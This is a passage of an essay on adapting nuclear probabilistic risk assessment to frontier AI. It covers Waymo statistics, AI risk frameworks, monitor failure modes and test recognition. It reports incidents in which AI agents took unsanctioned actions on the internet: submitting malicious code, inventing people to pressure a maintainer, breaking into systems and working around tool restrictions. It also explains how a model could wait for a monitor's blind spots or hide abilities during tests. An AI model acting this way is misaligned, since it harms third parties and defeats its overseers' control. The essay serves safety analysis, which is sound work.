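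Pipes and valves can't have a failure rate of zero, so the case for the ESBWR as a whole has to rely more on its simplicity and its similarity to existing plants. Gravity-driven cooling is a good reason to expect fewer failures than in a plant that depends on pumps, but it is much harder to say how many fewer. Similarity helps with ordinary parts, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a measure of how similar two software products are, and the same seems true of reactors. Even 20,000 failure-free reactor-years would support a rate of only about 1.5×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, so simplicity and similarity would have to justify lowering it by a further factor of 9,000. A factor of ten or a hundred seems defensible for a simpler design, but it is hard to see how anyone would justify the rest without the PRA itself.

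### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are AI systems with an operating record. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far they would have to drive to show that they were safe. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years.

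Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has now driven almost exactly that far. Waymo says its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, far too large a difference to be luck. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

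Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. It groups them with serious-injury crashes, and its figures imply about three crashes in the combined category, where human drivers would have had 58. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate, depending on how many of the three were fatal.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper bound per 100 million miles |
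|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Even with no deaths, the mileage would not quite be enough to show that Waymo is no worse than the 2016 national average. The comparison is rough because that average counts deaths rather than crashes and includes freeways and country roads. Showing that deaths are also 82% rarer would take about 1.5 billion miles without one. In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so a single death like this could raise the bound by more than half.

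Most people would still guess that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, and the injury figures are a good reason to think so. But that inference assumes that deaths fall roughly in line with injuries, and the reduction in injury crashes has varied by type of crash. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections were down 96%, but its rear-end injury crashes were down only 48%.

The cars' software also keeps changing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them, and that older data are especially hard to reuse with machine learning because nobody can explain exactly what an update has changed. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because separating them would leave too few for each. If one version drove 30 million miles without a death before Waymo replaced it, the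 upper bound on its death rate would be 10 per 100 million miles, nine times the human average.

Discarding all the miles driven before an update seems too strict, since most updates presumably leave most of the driving behavior unchanged. Researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to use evidence from before a change, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). One version assumes that the change was an improvement, but someone has to justify that assumption.

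Waymo's experience on freeways shows how it can fail. California restricted Waymo's freeway driving in May 2026 after several of its cars entered construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, made corrections and began restoring them in late July. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and six days later the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo again paused freeway rides nationwide.

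The 82% figure covers only ordinary streets, so none of this affects it. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have appeared in its crash rates even if those included freeways. The regulator acted on near misses, long before there were enough freeway miles to estimate how often the cars would kill someone there.

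## Can the same kind of model be built for a frontier AI system?

California's regulator could act on Waymo's near misses because a car that drives into a construction zone is obviously closer to a crash. With frontier AI systems, it is less clear which events lead towards a catastrophe, and none has happened whose causes could be traced. Anyone who wants a yearly probability has to break the accident down into smaller events and combine their probabilities, as GE Hitachi did for the ESBWR. That requires a definition of the accident, a list of the ways it could start, and a list of the barriers that could stop it.

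### The PRA for AI framework

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is the main attempt to apply the method to AI. The researchers work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a non-profit, and call their framework PRA for AI.

GE's analysts started from a catalogue of events at operating reactors. The AI project's website, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, suggests some equivalents, such as a hostile user getting past a model's safeguards, further training that changes its behaviour, or a sudden jump in its capabilities. But there is no long record of such events to draw on, so assessors work through the features of the system that could cause harm, and the places where harm could occur. The framework calls these "aspects" and sorts them into four categories:

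- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry or cybersecurity
- affordances, meaning what the system can reach and use, such as the internet
- impact domains, such as infrastructure or people's health

Each category branches into individual hazards, but these are only examples, and assessors add their own. For each aspect, they ask what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be while everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from competence, such as effective help with an attack, and from incompetence, such as bad decisions in running a power plant. In more thorough assessments, they also examine pairs of aspects, because one can make another more dangerous. For example, knowledge of cybersecurity is more dangerous in a system with access to a live network.

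Assessors then trace a pathway from the source to the harm. It has six elements, which Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate with an AI system that answers questions from a store of documents:

1. The system can take in documents from outside (source aspect).
2. An attacker could write a document with hidden instructions (hazard near the source).
3. The system processes the document and stores it (intermediate step).
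4. It later retrieves the document during routine work and follows the instructions (propagation).
5. It sends confidential data to an outsider (hazard near the harm).
6. People lose privacy and security (terminal aspect).

Assessors can work forwards from the source, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. They estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it, then place the whole scenario in a likelihood band. Most bands cover a factor of ten. The top one runs from certainty to 1 in 10, and the lowest ordinary one from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million. The ESBWR's claimed 1-in-60-million chance of core damage per reactor-year would fall in that band.

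Severity has six bands, which assessors can judge by deaths, economic damage or several other measures.

| Severity level | Minimum deaths |
|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 |
| 2. Tragic | 20 |
| 3. Severe | 700 |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million |

A lookup table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. For example, a global catastrophe with a chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million gets a 6, as does a severe event with a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Their expected deaths are roughly similar, at 5 to 50 for the global catastrophe and 7 to 70 for the severe event, based on the minimum death toll for each.

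A nuclear analyst usually describes uncertainty with a probability distribution for each input. PRA for AI relies instead on the width of the bands and on a written record of the evidence, the assumptions and how much the result depends on them. Team members make their estimates separately, then compare their reasoning where they disagree widely. The final result uses the highest estimate left after that discussion, to avoid understating the risk.

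The main output is a report card that shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects and for the system as a whole. A matrix also counts the scenarios at each likelihood and severity, and a log records the reasoning. A core damage frequency is a sum over all the accident sequences, and none of these outputs is equivalent to it. If a system had 100 separate scenarios for a global catastrophe, each with a 1-in-500,000 chance, the total would be about 1 in 5,000. That total rates level 8, but the report card would show level 7 because it takes the maximum, and a reader would have to find the other 99 scenarios in the matrix.

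Wisakanto and colleagues said they planned to publish case studies. In November 2025, the project's website still offered a year-old alpha version of the workbook and listed no completed assessment of a real model.

### What SaferAI takes from nuclear power and aviation

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared how five industries use risk models. Nearly all of the researchers work at SaferAI, a research organisation. They found that all five industries combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a system has to meet however unlikely the accident is.

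Nuclear plant designers must show that a plant can survive a fixed list of severe accidents under pessimistic assumptions, such as a major pipe break combined with the worst single failure of a safety system. A PRA then covers a much wider range of accidents with realistic assumptions. Aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, and manufacturers use probabilities for many other hazards. The US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight doesn't accept PRAs as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them.

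Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI, with guarantees against the worst outcomes and probabilities for the rest. They concede that the guarantees aren't available yet. A general-purpose system has too many uses for anyone to write a complete list of severe accidents, it may find ways around its rules, and nobody can directly test a catastrophic loss of control. They therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

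This gap also affects how much an AI developer could rely on a PRA. If the ESBWR's PRA is wrong, the plant has still passed the deterministic tests. An AI developer whose PRA was wrong would have no other evidence as strong as those tests.

### A misuse pathway

SaferAI has gone furthest with cyberattacks. It set out its method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and applied it in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that this work produced nine risk models, but still describes the field as "nascent". According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the models estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. The example below uses the same four quantities with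 invented values.

| | Without the model | With the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 300 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $12 million | 1.2 |
| Expected damage per year | $200 million | $864 million | 4.3 |

No single quantity rises by more than 60%, but the expected damage more than quadruples. A test that measured only how much the model improves an attacker's chance of success would miss most of the increase.

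Analysts can break down the chance of success further, as they would in an event tree. Suppose an attacker has to get into a network (50% chance of success), reach the important machines (40%), avoid detection (50%) and do the damage (20%). Multiplying these chances gives the 2% in the table. For cyberattacks, analysts can take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used.

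Multiplying the steps has the same pitfall as multiplying the failure probabilities of two valves. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models treat their inputs as independent, although a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose that we don't know whether a model is weak, with a 20% chance at each of four steps, or strong, with a 60% chance. If both are equally likely, the average chance per step is 40%, and multiplying four of these gives 2.6%. But the model is either weak at everything or strong at everything, so the true average is

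(0.2⁴ + 0.6⁴) ÷ 2 ≈ 6.6%

To get a yearly frequency of catastrophe, the analyst also needs the share of successful attacks that do catastrophic damage. In the first example, attackers succeed 72 times a year with the model. If one success in 10,000 were catastrophic, there would be 0.0072 catastrophes a year, or about one every 140 years, compared with one every 500 years without the model.

Most of these quantities are clearly defined, even if they are hard to measure. An attacker either gets into a network or doesn't, and the victim can at least estimate the damage. The comparison "without the model" is less clearly defined. As attackers adopt AI for routine work, fewer attacks without it will be available as a baseline. The analyst also has to decide whether "without the model" means without any AI or with the next best model, and the two definitions could give very different answers.

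### A loss-of-control pathway

In the second pathway, the AI system itself causes the accident. A simple event tree has four branches: the system has harmful aims, it gets an opportunity to act on them, nobody detects this in time, and the response fails. Touzet and colleagues sketch a similar model, in which barriers such as adversarial testing come before a loss of human control and barriers such as an emergency shutdown come after it.

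| Branch | A definition someone could check | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful aims | None agreed | Whether behaviour that appears only in some situations counts as an aim |
| Opportunity | The system has a permission from a list of dangerous ones | Routes to harm that nobody listed |
| Detection fails | No alert within a set time | Whether an alert that staff dismiss counts |
| Response fails | The system keeps running after an order to stop it | Harm done before the order, or only partial control afterwards |

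Detection and response resemble a reactor's safety functions, and developers can test them with drills. Opportunity is partly clear, because a developer knows which permissions it has granted. The first branch is the hardest to define, and it behaves differently from the initiating events in a nuclear PRA.

A pipe breaks at a more or less random time. Harmful aims would be a lasting property of the model, present all year or not at all. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has such aims. If it has them, it makes 1,000 attempts a year, and its monitor misses one in 100. Assume that each missed attempt leads to a loss of control. Multiplying as in a nuclear PRA gives

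0.01 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 0.1 per year

or one loss of control per decade. But that is an average over two very different cases. There is a 99% chance that nothing happens, and a 1% chance of a model that would succeed about ten times a year if it could keep trying. The chance of at least one loss of control this year is therefore about 1%, rather than 10%.

Even the 1% assumes that the developer keeps running the model after catching it hundreds of times. If the developer withdraws it for good after the first alert, the model succeeds only if the monitor misses its first attempt, and the yearly chance falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. An analyst would have to define "response" before drawing the tree, because the definition can change the result 100-fold even when the model and the monitor are the same.

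Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report that loss of control has no equivalent of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Two teams could therefore draw quite different trees for the same system, which would make their results hard to compare.

### Retraining and missing components

GE could settle on one design for its reactor, but developers retrain AI models and connect them to new tools. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Their method requires assessors to state whether an assessment covers a single build, a version or a whole product series, including future models. They recommend a new assessment after a major update.

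Reactors change too, though usually one part at a time. When GE redesigned the ESBWR's isolation condensers, its analysts could update the relevant fault trees and see the effect. But if a developer retrains a model to make it better at programming, no diagram shows what else has changed, so assessors have to reconsider every estimate that depends on the model's behaviour. Adding a tool, such as internet access, is more like modifying a plant, because assessors can identify many of the pathways that use it.

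The lack of a diagram also makes it hard to build a fault tree for the model itself. A neural network consists of billions of numbers set by training, and Touzet and colleagues point out that it has no components that someone could evaluate separately.

Nuclear PRA has a milder version of this problem with software. Analysts can treat a program as a single block with one failure probability and limit how low they set it, as with the British floor of 10⁻⁴ per demand.

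A risk assessment could also treat an AI model as a single block, surrounded by parts that do have clear boundaries, such as access controls, human approval and a shutdown mechanism. But the block would account for far more of the risk than software does in the ESBWR, where water can still flow downhill once the valves are open. If a model mishandled one dangerous request in 10,000 and received a million of them a day, it would fail 100 times a day. The barriers around it would have to prevent most of the harm, and some of those barriers may also be AI models.

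### Copies with the same weights

Common-cause failures already dominate the ESBWR's calculated risk, even though its valves are separate objects that can come from different batches. Copies of an AI model all have the same weights, the numbers set during training, so they are more like copies of a program, and any fault in the weights is present in every copy.

Suppose three copies of a model review each action of an AI system, and any one of them can block it. Each copy misses 1% of harmful actions. If the misses were independent, all three copies would miss one harmful action in a million. If half of each copy's misses come from a blind spot in the shared weights, all three miss about one in 200, which is 5,000 times as many. Adding a fourth copy would hardly lower that rate, because it would have the same blind spot.

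The problem could be worse if the monitor is a copy of the system it monitors. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system has harmful aims, and a separate monitor without such aims would miss 1% of the system's attempts to cause harm. The chance that the system has harmful aims and gets its first attempt past that monitor is 1 in 10,000. If the monitor is a copy that shares the harmful aims and lets everything through, the chance is 1 in 100. The first and third branches of the loss-of-control tree would then have the same cause, and multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would understate the risk 100-fold. Different instructions might make a copy behave differently as a monitor, but someone would have to show that they do.

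GE dealt with the equivalent problem by adding a backup control system from a second manufacturer. An AI developer could use a monitor from another company, or one that isn't a neural network. Another company's monitor may help less than it seems to, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Knight and Leveson's programs often failed together even though they were written separately. Wisakanto and colleagues list "correlation" among the ways harm can spread, and call for better methods for modeling failures that several AI systems share.

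Because copies of an AI model share the same weights, a failure frequency per copy would also be misleading. Identical reactors can have the same design flaw, but each usually needs its own broken pipe or stuck valve before the flaw matters, so doubling the fleet roughly doubles the expected number of accidents. A million copies of an AI model could receive the same harmful instruction on the same afternoon. If they fail together, doubling the number of copies might double the damage without changing the frequency. It makes more sense to estimate the yearly probability of failure for everything that runs on the same weights.

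### Attackers and systems that adapt

An assessment of AI misuse has to include attackers, because their actions are the initiating events. Nuclear analysts can leave sabotage to separate security reviews, because most reactor accidents don't involve an attacker.

Attackers also respond to what defenders do. Suppose they make 1,000 attempts a year by a route that works 10% of the time, and succeed 100 times. If a defender then closes that route, a model that assumes attackers don't change their behavior would predict no more successes. But if the attackers switch all 1,000 attempts to a second route that works 2% of the time, they succeed 20 times a year. They may also learn from failure, so their hundredth attempt may be more likely to succeed than their first.

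Jackson and colleagues consider it technically feasible to include these reactions in the model but note that doing so adds many more uncertain inputs. The alternative is to keep the model simple and update it often, but participants at their workshop doubted that the field had enough people and money to do this.

An AI system might itself behave like an attacker. In the loss-of-control example, the monitor missed one attempt in 100, as if at random. If those misses all came from situations that the monitor handles badly, and the system could recognise such situations, it could wait for one and would almost always succeed. The 1% miss rate would then describe the monitor's performance in tests, but not against this system. Touzet and colleagues add that risk models may become less accurate if AI systems routinely hide their abilities during tests.

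The part of a nuclear plant most like a frontier AI system is the human operator, who can improvise, misunderstand a situation and switch off equipment that the plant needs. Nuclear analysts have found operators' harmful actions harder to model than their failures to act. Designers cope partly by relying less on people. With passive systems like the ESBWR's, a confused crew is less likely to cause an accident by failing to act.

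Developers can similarly limit what an AI system is able to do. If a system has no access to a power grid's controls, and that restriction holds, an analyst can assess the risk of harm through those controls without knowing the system's aims. But the system may need that access to be useful, and the analyst has to consider its aims again with every permission the developer grants.

### Defining the end state

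The ESBWR's PRA defines core damage by a temperature limit, but there is no similarly clear line for a catastrophe from an AI system. One option is to use the severity bands in PRA for AI. Some laws also set thresholds. Jackson and colleagues give California's as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

These thresholds describe the final harm, which corresponds to Level 3 of a nuclear PRA. Core damage comes earlier in an accident, and its definition is also a convention, since the fuel doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 2,200 °F. AI researchers could agree on similar intermediate states. One candidate is an AI system running on computers that its developer doesn't control and can't shut down. Another is an attacker gaining control of part of a power grid. Investigators could check whether either had happened without agreeing on the system's aims.

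Core damage is a useful end state because most of a reactor's radioactive material is in the fuel. If the core stays intact, most routes to a very large release are closed, so the core damage frequency covers a large part of the danger. But AI has no equivalent of the core. Someone could use a model to help make a biological weapon while the model ran normally on its developer's own computers, without either of the two intermediate states occurring.

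An AI assessment would therefore need several end states, each with its own trees, and its total would leave out any kind of catastrophe nobody had listed. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that, for this reason, many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough.

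## Where would the probabilities for an AI system come from?

Even if analysts agreed on a set of end states and drew a tree for each, they would still need a probability for every branch. GE Hitachi took most of its probabilities from decades of records on valves, pumps and pipes. For a frontier AI system, analysts can draw on pre-release tests, measurements of the model's capabilities, incidents, and expert opinion.

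### Test conversations

The most direct way to estimate the probability of failure is to run the model many times and count the failures. Suppose a developer runs a billion test conversations that faithfully represent real use, and none goes wrong. By the rule of three, the failure rate is then at most about 3 per billion. But people query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). At roughly a trillion queries a year, a rate of 3 per billion still allows 3,000 failures annually. To show that the model fails less than once a year, the developer would need three trillion tests without a failure, equivalent to three years of everyone's use.

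As with successful cyberattacks, an analyst would also need to know what share of those failures would be catastrophic, and the tests don't show that.

Real safety tests use far fewer than a billion conversations, and many try each request only once. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When each model gave its single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the other four models, this second figure ranged from 18% to 99.5%. The researchers also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, which makes it hard to say what a representative set of tests would be.

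### Estimating what the tests don't reach

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, describe a way to learn from tests in which nothing goes wrong. Even a request the model refuses has some small chance of getting a harmful answer. Researchers can calculate that chance for a particular harmful sentence from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word, without waiting for the sentence to appear. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability.

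Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues looked at how these top values grow as the number of requests grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate rare floods, suggests that for large n

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

The researchers fit the constants C and k to the ten riskiest requests in the test, then use the formula for values of n that the test didn't reach. In the invented example below, −ln Q falls by 30% with every tenfold increase in requests.

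| Number of requests (n) | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 14 | 8 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 1 in 120 |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests would have measured only the first two rows and would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer. The forecast is that a million requests would include about one that gets a harmful answer once in 120 tries.

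Jones and colleagues checked the method on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. They also forecast, with small errors, how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, but they warn that these answers may not reflect what the model would do in an open-ended task.

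The deployments in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests. Going from a billion tests to a trillion conversations is also a factor of 1,000, but nobody has checked the formula near that scale. The method also assumes that future requests resemble the test requests. Attackers who adapt to the model would break that assumption.

An earlier line of work began with very small language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center tested methods for estimating how often models with one to four layers produce a particular word fragment in response to random text. The models were small enough that the researchers could find the true rates by running each one on about 4.3 billion inputs. They chose fragments with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then allowed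 each method only about 65,000 runs, too few to expect a given fragment to appear even once.

Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output. The first, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the output likely, samples mostly from those, and gives each result a lower weight to correct for the search. The second needs no example of the rare output. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 real runs give 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. This method treats the two parts as independent, much as GE's early PRA treated the errors on two valves.

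Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better. However, importance sampling has to find at least one triggering input, and developers would most want to know about dangerous behaviours that nobody can trigger. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest outputs the search often finds nothing, so the estimate is zero. It also reports that recombining the parts tends to overestimate rare events, because the parts aren't fully independent. For a safety assessment, overestimating a risk is better than underestimating it.

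Their own method divides the rare event into stages, each a step closer to the rare output, and multiplies:

P(rare output) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stage 2) × …

A program can estimate a 1% chance from a few thousand samples, and four stages with a 1% chance each multiply to 1 in 100 million. An event tree reaches small numbers by the same multiplication. Parulekar and Liu again tested only models with one to four layers.

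Other researchers have moved to larger models. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, sample from that version, and correct for the difference. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and that the original model is 50,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate for the original is then

(500 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ 50,000) = 1 in 100,000

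If about 1 in 100,000 answers were harmful, ordinary sampling would need about 300,000 answers to find three harmful ones. In one set of experiments, importance sampling matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, for probabilities down to around 1 in 10,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also uses importance sampling. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. It samples from the original model and keeps shifting its effort towards half-written answers that look likely to turn harmful.

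These methods could estimate the probability of one kind of branch quite well, such as the chance that a model gives usable instructions in response to a known type of request. But someone still has to specify the requests and supply a program that recognises a harmful answer. Neither is easy for a loss of control, which might take thousands of steps that each look harmless.

### Models that recognise tests

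All of this assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), including two researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use for their benchmark, *EvalDetectBench*, showed them to 12 models, and asked questions such as whether the interaction seemed to have arisen naturally.

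Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. A model that guessed would score 0.5 and a perfect one would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's models, the newest scored highest. Several newer generations have come out since, so today's models are probably better at telling tests from real use.

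A model's measured ability to tell tests from real use depends partly on how researchers assemble the records. Li and colleagues found that all the models they compared tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. They corrected for this, but the result shows that a model can pick up on cues that have little to do with testing.

A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken the evidence from the billion clean tests. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, never mistakes real use for a test, and otherwise fails at some fixed rate. Then only the tests it doesn't recognise provide evidence about that rate.

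| Share of tests the model doesn't recognise | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures allowed in a trillion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 per billion | 3,000 |
| 10% | 3 per 100 million | 30,000 |
| 1% | 3 per 10 million | 300,000 |
| 0% | None | No limit |

Developers can't easily find out which row they are in. They can count how often the model says it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates in safety tests and real traffic, except in one test that involved attempts to get past the model's safeguards. The report adds that a model may be aware of a test even if it doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this caution with its finding that, in all six models studied, a simple statistical method applied to their internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones to some extent.

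A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of test recognition and its effects in open models, and only one of 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. The table's assumption that recognition always leads to good behaviour is therefore pessimistic, and many models may be far from it. Li and colleagues note that a model might even behave worse in a test if it concludes that its actions have no consequences. Tests could then overestimate the risk.

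### From benchmark scores to misuse

Misuse assessments usually start with what an AI model can do. Touzet and colleagues stress that capability scores aren't risk estimates, because they leave out who would attack, whom they would target and what would stop them. SaferAI's cyber risk models use expert judgment to fill this gap. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the input is the hardest task an AI model can complete in one attempt on a set of hacking exercises. Experts then estimate how likely an attacker with such a model would be to succeed at each step of an attack.

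The experts estimate the probability of each step assuming that the previous step has succeeded. In the earlier example of a model that was either weak or strong at all four steps, the correct estimates are 40%, 50%, 56% and 59%, because each success makes it more likely that the model is strong. Experts may not actually raise their estimates in this way.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* puts the process at up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model, by experts with a rare mix of skills. Because this is slow, SaferAI has also tried asking a language model to play experts with different professional backgrounds. This gives repeatable estimates quickly, but the simulated experts all run on the same weights, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among real experts, and the spread of their estimates may be much too narrow.

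For biological misuse, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) produced a yearly probability. It surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong track records, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% per year, rising to 1.5% if a language model could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the specialists didn't expect a model to do this before 2030, but the researchers had OpenAI's o3 model tested and found that it had reached that level in 2025.

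By the specialists' own reasoning, their estimate should then have risen fivefold at once. We can't soon learn from experience whether they were right about the size of the increase, because ruling out a yearly risk of 1.5% by the rule of three would take 200 years without such an epidemic. But their predictions about the test result could be checked within months, and most of the specialists were wrong.

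### Incidents as precursors

In July 2026, AISI was testing seven AI models by asking them to break into simulated computer networks and find protected data. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

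AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks and left internet access on, which was normal for its tests. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But Mythos 5 sometimes behaved this way even with the correct instructions.

Events like these look like precursors in the nuclear sense, but it's hard to estimate a rate by counting them when the runs aren't independent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs had been independent, the true rate under those conditions would probably lie between 11% and 35%. But they had a kind of common-cause failure that pumps and valves don't have, in which one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts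 it had left behind.

The rate also depends on which records are counted in the denominator. Anthropic found four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, involving seven runs, in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests that might have had internet access, and later widened the search to 481 million records of all kinds.

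| Runs counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 runs of Mythos 5 at AISI | 43 runs of the same test | 1 in 5 |
| 6 runs at Anthropic | 141,000 cyber tests in the first search | 1 in 24,000 |
| 7 runs at Anthropic | 9.2 million records with signs of internet access | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 7 runs at Anthropic | 481 million records in the wider search | 1 in 69 million |

The last rate happens to be close to the ESBWR's one in 60 million, but it means very little because most of those records come from situations in which the model had no chance to attack anyone. A useful denominator would count the occasions when a model had internet access, a hard task and no effective safeguard. To get a yearly frequency for real use, an analyst would also need to know how often those conditions occur together outside tests.

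A count needs full reporting too. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January 2026, which staff found in August only because they were gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator. AISI noticed its own incident because general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent with less conspicuous traffic might have gone unnoticed. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further, milder cases in which Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. Such a report is valuable, but if the number of known incidents rises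 after a company starts looking harder, the rise may be due more to the search than to a change in the models' behavior.

Finally, the analyst has to estimate how close each event came to a catastrophe. The NRC can run an event through a model of the plant where it happened, but no comparable model exists for AI. At AISI, one maintainer stopped the attack. In Anthropic's worst case, Mythos 5 got further: it published a malicious software package, 15 systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database. The analyst would have to estimate how many more barriers stood between that and, say, 50 deaths. An analyst could guess that each of the 17 runs at AISI and Anthropic had a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, or a 1-in-10-million chance, and neither guess would be obviously unreasonable. Together, the runs would count as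 0.017 catastrophes under the first guess and 0.0000017 under the second.

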